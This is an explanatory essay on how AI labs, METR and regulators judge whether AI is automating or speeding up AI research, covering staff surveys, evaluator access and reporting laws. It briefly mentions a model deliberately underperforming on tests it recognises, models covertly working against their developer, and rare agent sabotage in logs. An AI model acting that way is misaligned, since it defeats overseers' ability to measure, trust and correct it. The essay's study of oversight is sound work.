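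RE-Bench, a set of METR tasks that experts worked on for eight hours, can help rule out automation, because an agent that fails most one-day tasks is unlikely to replace a whole team at Google. A high score is much less informative, since the tasks cover only a small part of such a team's work. RE-Bench also doesn't measure whether Google's progress has sped up. Google would have to track its own models over time to find out.

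### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's tests come closer to its own working conditions. In September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra was below its High level after tests that included 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments. These bugs suited a threshold about OpenAI's researchers, but the agent worked on them alone, while the High level concerns how much a researcher gains from having help.

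OpenAI's usage records bear on this more directly. If each of the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI used per human workday in August was worth a share *v* of a good engineer's day, the agents matched one assistant per researcher when

3.1 × *v* = 1

so *v* only had to be about 0.32. By November, when OpenAI was using 5.7 agent-workdays, the required value had fallen to about 0.18. A lab could therefore reach High by running more agents, even if each agent stayed as good as before. These are averages, though, and the threshold refers to every researcher. Four mediocre agents may also be worth less than one good assistant, because someone has to supervise all four.

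OpenAI's October survey offers another rough check. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep coding agents. For a team of ten, that makes six people with agents worth as much as ten without, so the agents add the equivalent of four people, or about 0.67 for each of the six. If agents gave everyone a full engineer's worth of help, five people with agents would equal ten without, and the team would give up half its headcount. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents were about two-thirds of the way to High. The estimate assumes that an engineer is equal to an average team member and that the researchers' guesses are accurate, so it can't replace a measurement.

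In November, OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model at this level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model reached it earlier. The card's biology chapter covers tests for both High and Critical, but its self-improvement chapter has a section only on tests for High.

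Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting that the model reached High, but doubts that its safeguards would be enough if it mattered most. He also highlights the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which would matter if OpenAI used low test scores to argue that the model was still below Critical. This possibility doesn't undermine the High rating, since a model can't reach a threshold by holding back.

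### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has gradually moved from fixed tests to overall judgements. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped this approach, arguing that such tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution. It also admitted that some of its tests had not used basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. A lab can easily do this when it uses a model for research, so those tests may have understated what the models could do.

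By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. The tasks were short and clearly defined, so these scores didn't show that the model could do a researcher's job. But Anthropic could no longer use low scores to show that the model fell short of the threshold, and it had no test that could confirm the model had reached it.

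At the start of that month, the policy still used an earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the program that runs the model as an agent). Five did not at first choose the lowest-risk answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

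On 24 February, Anthropic replaced its whole policy, and AI R&D-4 no longer applied. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic used the same survey to argue more broadly that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It reasoned that a model that can't easily replace a junior researcher can't automate the work of a whole lab.

This is a strong argument about full automation. But the survey is weak evidence about acceleration, because people could all keep their jobs and still work much faster.

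### What METR found wrong with the survey

METR began an official review of this part of the Risk Report in March, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish that the risk was very low.

Some of the problems came from the way Anthropic asked the question. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought there was a 1% chance and someone who thought there was a 45% chance would both have chosen it. Even if all 16 people had chosen it immediately, Anthropic couldn't have told whether its staff thought the chance was negligible or close to 50%. METR suggested adding an answer such as "under 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

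METR considered this a significant flaw, and the small sample a minor one. The sample does leave a lot of uncertainty, though. If 16 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

The initial answers were less reassuring. Five out of 16 is 31%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 56%.

The wording could also have influenced the replies. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether ASL-4, a stricter set of safeguards, applied. A label above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it plausible that this would lead staff to answer in ways that made the model look less capable.

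Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, which could distort a result even if nobody pressured them. For example, suppose 30 of 100 staff think the model will probably reach the threshold and 70 don't, but a fifth of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. The survey then records 38 high-risk answers, of which 24 are correct and 14 are mistaken. If the company talks to those 38 people and corrects the 14 mistakes, 24 high-risk answers remain. It never contacts the six people who mistakenly gave a low-risk answer, so it reports 24% when the true figure is 30%.

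In this example, accepting all the answers without following up would have given an even less accurate result, so the mistake would be to follow up only on answers from one side. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic had also miscounted an answer. One of the five never directly said that the chance was under 50%, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had treated a missing response as a negative one. The correct count was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer.

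METR also doubted this kind of survey more generally, because its trial with open-source developers had found that people could be wrong even about whether AI was saving them time. Anthropic's staff had a harder task, because they had to predict what a model could do after three more months of work on its tools. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model.

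Asking staff about their own work put the assessment in the right setting, because they knew the private code, the computing clusters and the duties of a junior researcher, which no outside tester could easily have copied. But their answers were weaker measurements than test scores. They were also judging their own employer's product, and Anthropic had told them which decision depended on the result, so they might have understated the model's ability. Someone worried about AI safety might instead exaggerate it to get stronger safeguards. Asking more people the same question wouldn't remove either bias.

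### Acceleration without full automation

METR's objection to the overall argument would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. METR described a lab in which AI does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, while people decide only the overall direction. AI progress could then speed up massively even though the research wasn't fully automated.

If setting the direction takes a tenth of a lab's research time and models do the rest, Amdahl's law implies that the lab could work up to ten times as fast, given enough computing power. A researcher there could still truthfully answer that no model was ready to replace a colleague, because colleagues also set directions.

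METR also questioned the use of AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic assumed that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in each field.

### Why METR still agreed that the risk was very low

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own tests gave no sign that the model could automate research in key fields. The model had also been publicly available for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also privately shared evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence useful but not sufficient without the outside evidence.

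METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. It also marked itself "uncertain" about whether showing that the model couldn't fully automate research was enough to call the risk low.

The decisive evidence thus came from outside the lab. Such evidence can be enough when a model is far below a threshold. If an agent still fails at much simpler tasks, private code and extra GPUs are unlikely to turn it into a replacement for Anthropic's research staff. Outside evidence becomes less useful as models approach the threshold, because a lab's private resources may then decide the result.

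A company also has no evidence from months of public use when it first uses a model internally, and it will never have any for a model it doesn't release. Customers' experience is weak evidence of how much a model speeds up research inside a lab with far more computing power than they have.

The review was out of date by the time METR finished it. The final versions, which METR shared with Anthropic on 27 April, covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic staff had been using the stronger Claude Mythos Preview since at least March.

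### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic was expected to respond to METR by correcting the missing answer in its Risk Report and adding that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR prepared a second version of its review on that basis. It kept its objections to the answer options, the framing and the gap in the argument about acceleration, because correcting the text couldn't resolve them. METR also recommended larger samples, neutral wording, and tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

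Anthropic has revised its threshold twice since February. That month's policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers weren't sure whether this meant faster progress or more productive researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant faster progress.

The revision in July dealt with a harder question. Suppose AI makes research three times as fast as it would otherwise be, but a chip shortage cuts progress in half:

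0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tripled the rate of progress but a slowdown from other causes left progress only 1.5 times as fast as before. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and progress may continue at a steady pace if the slowdown keeps offsetting AI's contribution.

The weakness of this choice is that if the shortage ended, progress would jump to three times the old rate without any improvement in the models. Anthropic could still act beforehand if it saw the change coming, because the threshold also covers a doubling that it expects. But it would have to predict the supply of chips as well as the abilities of its models. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply and says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

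The consequences of crossing the threshold are also less automatic than they once were. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level. The current policy treats many of the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to delaying its work only in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. This may make it easier for staff to admit that a model has crossed the threshold, because doing so has less serious consequences for the company, but it also means that a correct finding provides less protection.

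Anthropic's Risk Reports now cover some internal models as well as public ones. At a minimum, they must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report again covered automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed its separate estimates of total risk and of the risk Anthropic adds to what other companies already create. But he complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

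Since then, Anthropic and METR have published evidence that fits the threshold better than a survey about replacing junior researchers. Anthropic's September index graded how much of the work AI does, and METR's October assessment measured the pace of progress directly. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval that includes values above and below a doubling.

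However, METR compared recent progress with the pace before October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls to 1.9/1.2, or about 1.6. But AI was already helping before October 2025, and correcting for that could raise the ratio above 2.

Anthropic could therefore reach either verdict without disputing METR's measurement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is adequate.

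## What people outside the companies can check

The people who decide whether Anthropic has crossed its research threshold also run the company. At any lab that uses its own working conditions as the baseline, the people best placed to measure research capability have a stake in the result. Outsiders see only sandbox results and the figures the company chooses to publish.

The figures companies publish can be accurate and still mislead. A company can announce how much of its code AI writes without revealing how much computing power its agents use. Anthropic's index of automated research is unusually detailed, but Anthropic chose the method and Claude assigned the grades. Outsiders can also have trouble telling when evidence is weak. METR could show how little Anthropic's February staff survey proved partly because Anthropic let it see the questions.

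Outsiders could get better evidence in four ways:

| Remedy | What outsiders learn | Cost in secrecy and security | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published measures of use | Trends in how much research AI does | Competitors learn where a lab puts its resources | The company picks or misstates the figures |
| Tests that outsiders design and the lab runs | What a model achieves with private code and hardware | Small, if only scores leave the lab | The lab reports only the runs it likes |
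| Evaluators with staff-like access | How the lab works, including things nobody thought to ask about | Outsiders hold secrets that they could leak or lose | Narrow scope, redactions, dependence on goodwill |
| Legal duties to report | What every covered company has to tell a regulator | Government holds some of the secrets | Vague terms and unchecked summaries |

### Figures a company could publish

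In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock and colleagues sort useful disclosures into four categories. Capabilities covers how internal models differ from public ones and what share of the company's internal inference they use. Usage covers the tasks these models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Safety mitigations include monitoring and the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. Governance covers who may use the models, what they may not do with them, and how often the company revises its rules.

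The proposal applies to any model that does privileged tasks such as AI research, even if customers can use the same model, because a lab could speed up its research with a model it has already released. Charnock and colleagues want a report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer this to adding a section to each system card, because research continues between releases.

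Some of these disclosures would harm a company more than others. Disclosing a shift in inference towards internal models could reveal a new model long before its release and push competitors to automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence.

They also name four disclosures to start with, because these offer a lot of benefit for little burden:

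- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them
- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- which safeguards apply to internal models
- what proportion of training pipeline changes an expert reviews, and how

Outsiders could learn a good deal from this about how carefully a lab supervises its agents, but little about whether its research is speeding up. The short list doesn't include the share of inference that internal models use, which would be a better indicator of that.

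*Measuring AI R&D Automation* gets closer to acceleration with 14 proposed metrics. Companies should already have the data for some of them. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power:

capital share = computing costs / total research spending × 100

A lab's capital share, the portion of its spending on staff and computing that goes to computing, should rise as agents take over work from people, but it can also rise for other reasons. If a lab spends $2 billion on staff and $6 billion on computing, its capital share is 75%. If the price of computing then rises by 50% and the lab buys the same amount, the share rises to 82% without any additional automation.

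Another metric is how a lab divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal agents and other uses. Combining this with computing's share of research spending gives a more useful number, the share of research spending that goes to running agents. If computing makes up 75% of research spending and agents account for 20% of computing costs, then 15% of research spending goes to running agents.

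Cunningham and colleagues' spending test for self-sustaining acceleration requires this figure. With their higher value for γ, 0.3, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would raise this lab's research effort by about 4.5%, far below their 15% threshold. The test is rough, but a regulator could run it every quarter with two numbers from each company's accounts.

Other metrics are easier to misread. A fall in the number of researchers would suggest automation, but the number could also rise until automation is nearly complete, because each researcher becomes more valuable while some tasks still need people. A list of what agents may do without approval is of little use if staff approve every request without reading it. The paper therefore recommends reading the metrics together. For example, it would be worrying if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers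 found more defects in its work.

Data on how labs divide their computing power is commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals can hide the most important information, which is whether one lab has moved far ahead of the others. If agents use 5% of the computing power at three equally large labs and 45% at a fourth, the industry figure is 15%. A regulator therefore needs each company's number, even if the public sees only the total.

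Most of the metrics record automation that has already happened, and they might hardly change if a lab automated its last bottleneck and sped up dramatically. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and they could understate automation if they feared government intervention.

### Tests that a lab runs for outsiders

An outside group could write a test and have the lab run it on its unreleased models, using its own code and hardware. If the same model also took a sandbox version of the test, comparing the two scores would show whether the sandbox understates or overstates how well the model performs inside the lab.

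Suppose a lab gives the testers a numbered list of the last 2,000 research tasks its staff finished, without describing them. The testers pick 200 numbers at random. For each task, the lab restores the code and records from before the work began and runs its newest model. It then reports how often the model succeeds alone and how often with ten minutes of a researcher's help. The lab can't pick easy tasks, and it doesn't have to share its code.

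A lab can control how many times it runs a test and which results it reports. A lab that wants to stay below a danger threshold has a reason to report a low score, while one seeking investors may want a high one. Suppose a model succeeds on half of a lab's tasks, and the lab secretly runs five tests of 20 tasks each and reports only the worst result. On average it will report about 37% instead of 50%, even though every run was genuine. Agreeing on the number of runs in advance would prevent this, provided the lab kept to the agreement.

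Giving an auditor even a small amount of access would make cheating riskier. If the lab has misreported 20 of the 200 results and the auditor inspects the full records of 20 tasks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false result is about 89%. The auditor would see only a few pieces of private code. Random checks are much better at catching false results than at catching a lab that deliberately gave the model poor tools throughout, because in that case each record would be accurate.

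*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies hire external organisations to survey their staff with standard methods. An outside organisation could have avoided some of the problems that METR found in Anthropic's February survey.

Choosing fresh tasks each time keeps a model from training on the test, but it makes results harder to compare from year to year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. A lab could run both fixed and fresh tasks. If scores rose only on the fixed tasks, the model would probably have learned those particular tasks.

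### Evaluators inside the companies

A fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. People who work inside a lab can follow up on something unexpected, and they can watch a company over time instead of examining one model before its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this approach, covering a month of internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

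The companies couldn't veto the public report, but they could remove non-public information about themselves from it, and any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Each omission may have been reasonable, but METR needs the companies' permission to evaluate them again, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

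In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that labs bring outside evaluators into the company, and Anthropic committed to giving them access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Later that month, the two companies and four others signed a White House accord that promised independent external auditors, but the accord and the earlier pledges were all voluntary.

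Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the evaluation and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

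On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

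METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

METR couldn't have estimated acceleration at Anthropic without the company's data and staff. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't check the estimate and have to trust METR's judgement, though that is still much better than having to trust Anthropic's.

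### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

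If each of the six evaluators read one agent's log every ten minutes for eight hours, together they would read 288 logs a day, covering less than 1% of the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic had running at any one time in August. How serious this limit is depends on what the evaluators are looking for.

A small team with good access that reads 288 randomly chosen logs in a day could estimate how often agents need a researcher's correction to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to measure automation fairly well. But if one log in 10,000 contains an attempt at sabotage, the team has less than a 3% chance of seeing one that day, so it is unlikely to find rare misbehaviour without automated searches.

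Adding evaluators would also give more people access to a lab's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they got no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on company laptops should reduce the risk of theft, but it also lets the company see what they are doing.

### OpenAI's narrower version

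OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
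| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

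None of these projects measures how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research or checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They could reveal that an agent is untrustworthy, which matters a lot if agents help to train their successors. But outsiders would still have to rely on OpenAI's figures to know whether the company was approaching its Critical level for self-improvement.

The publication rules could also hinder such a measurement. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR drew on interviews with Anthropic staff to assess acceleration, and under Apollo's rules it might have had to leave out much of what they said.

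Mowshowitz also reports objections from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They think the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They have an obvious grievance, but they also have inside knowledge of the company. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

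OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and they may do so. It plans a longer project with Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. So the pilots could still lead to what Altman promised, but outsiders cannot compel OpenAI to deliver it.

### What the law requires

A legal duty would apply even to a company that didn't want to cooperate. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* compares the main frontier AI laws and proposals as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, address internal use most directly. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to show how they comply with the AI Act.

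| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular information on internal use | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk | The same | A general safety framework, with detailed model reports only for models that go on the market |
| What prompts an update | The company's own criteria | The company's own criteria | Significant changes, as judged by the company |
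| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a lab could use a new model in its research for weeks and still claim that extensive use hadn't begun.

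The EU's AI Act has a similar ambiguity. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use. An agent that helps train the next model fits both descriptions. The code of practice partly resolves this by requiring companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, but it lets them decide which risks are acceptable.

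The code also comes closest to accounting for the internal baseline. It calls for a lighter evaluation when a model's training compute, inference compute or affordances change, so a lab that gave an unchanged model more tools or more inference compute might have to assess it again. But the lab has to update its full report only if it has reason to believe the change materially undermines its earlier safety case.

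Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes might never meet that standard. If better tools and more training on internal data made an agent 2% more productive each week, it would be 29% more productive after a 13-week quarter, though no single change would look important. Even a quarterly report can miss a lot, since the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents grew about fortyfold in less than five months this year.

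Company reports may also contain little about acceleration. Under the state laws, companies submit summaries of catastrophic risk, and Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what information about internal deployments a company has to disclose. A company could conclude that the risk is low without stating how much of its computing power goes to agents or how much faster its models are improving. Regulators get the summary but not the underlying test data, and neither state law gives them an independent way to verify the summary.

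A regulator also has to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would let the federal government demand code, training data and model weights from developers. But if a company kept its best model for internal research, the government would have little sign that there was anything to demand. The bill's ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply wouldn't help either, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. New York makes large developers register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their internal models.

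Kwon and Casper describe several ways to close these gaps, each with a drawback. A law could apply whenever a company relies on a model for important work, whatever the company calls that work, but regulators would depend on the company to report it. The law could instead apply once a model had used a set amount of inference compute. That would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. Continuous logs with regular inspections would suit models that change every week, but regulators would need experts to interpret the logs.

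Penalties work only if someone finds out about a violation, and if a model never leaves the company, that person may well be an employee. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for dealing with critical safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in the RAISE Act. Even SB 53 may not protect a researcher who notices that agents have doubled the pace of her team's work, unless assessing or managing such risks is part of her job.
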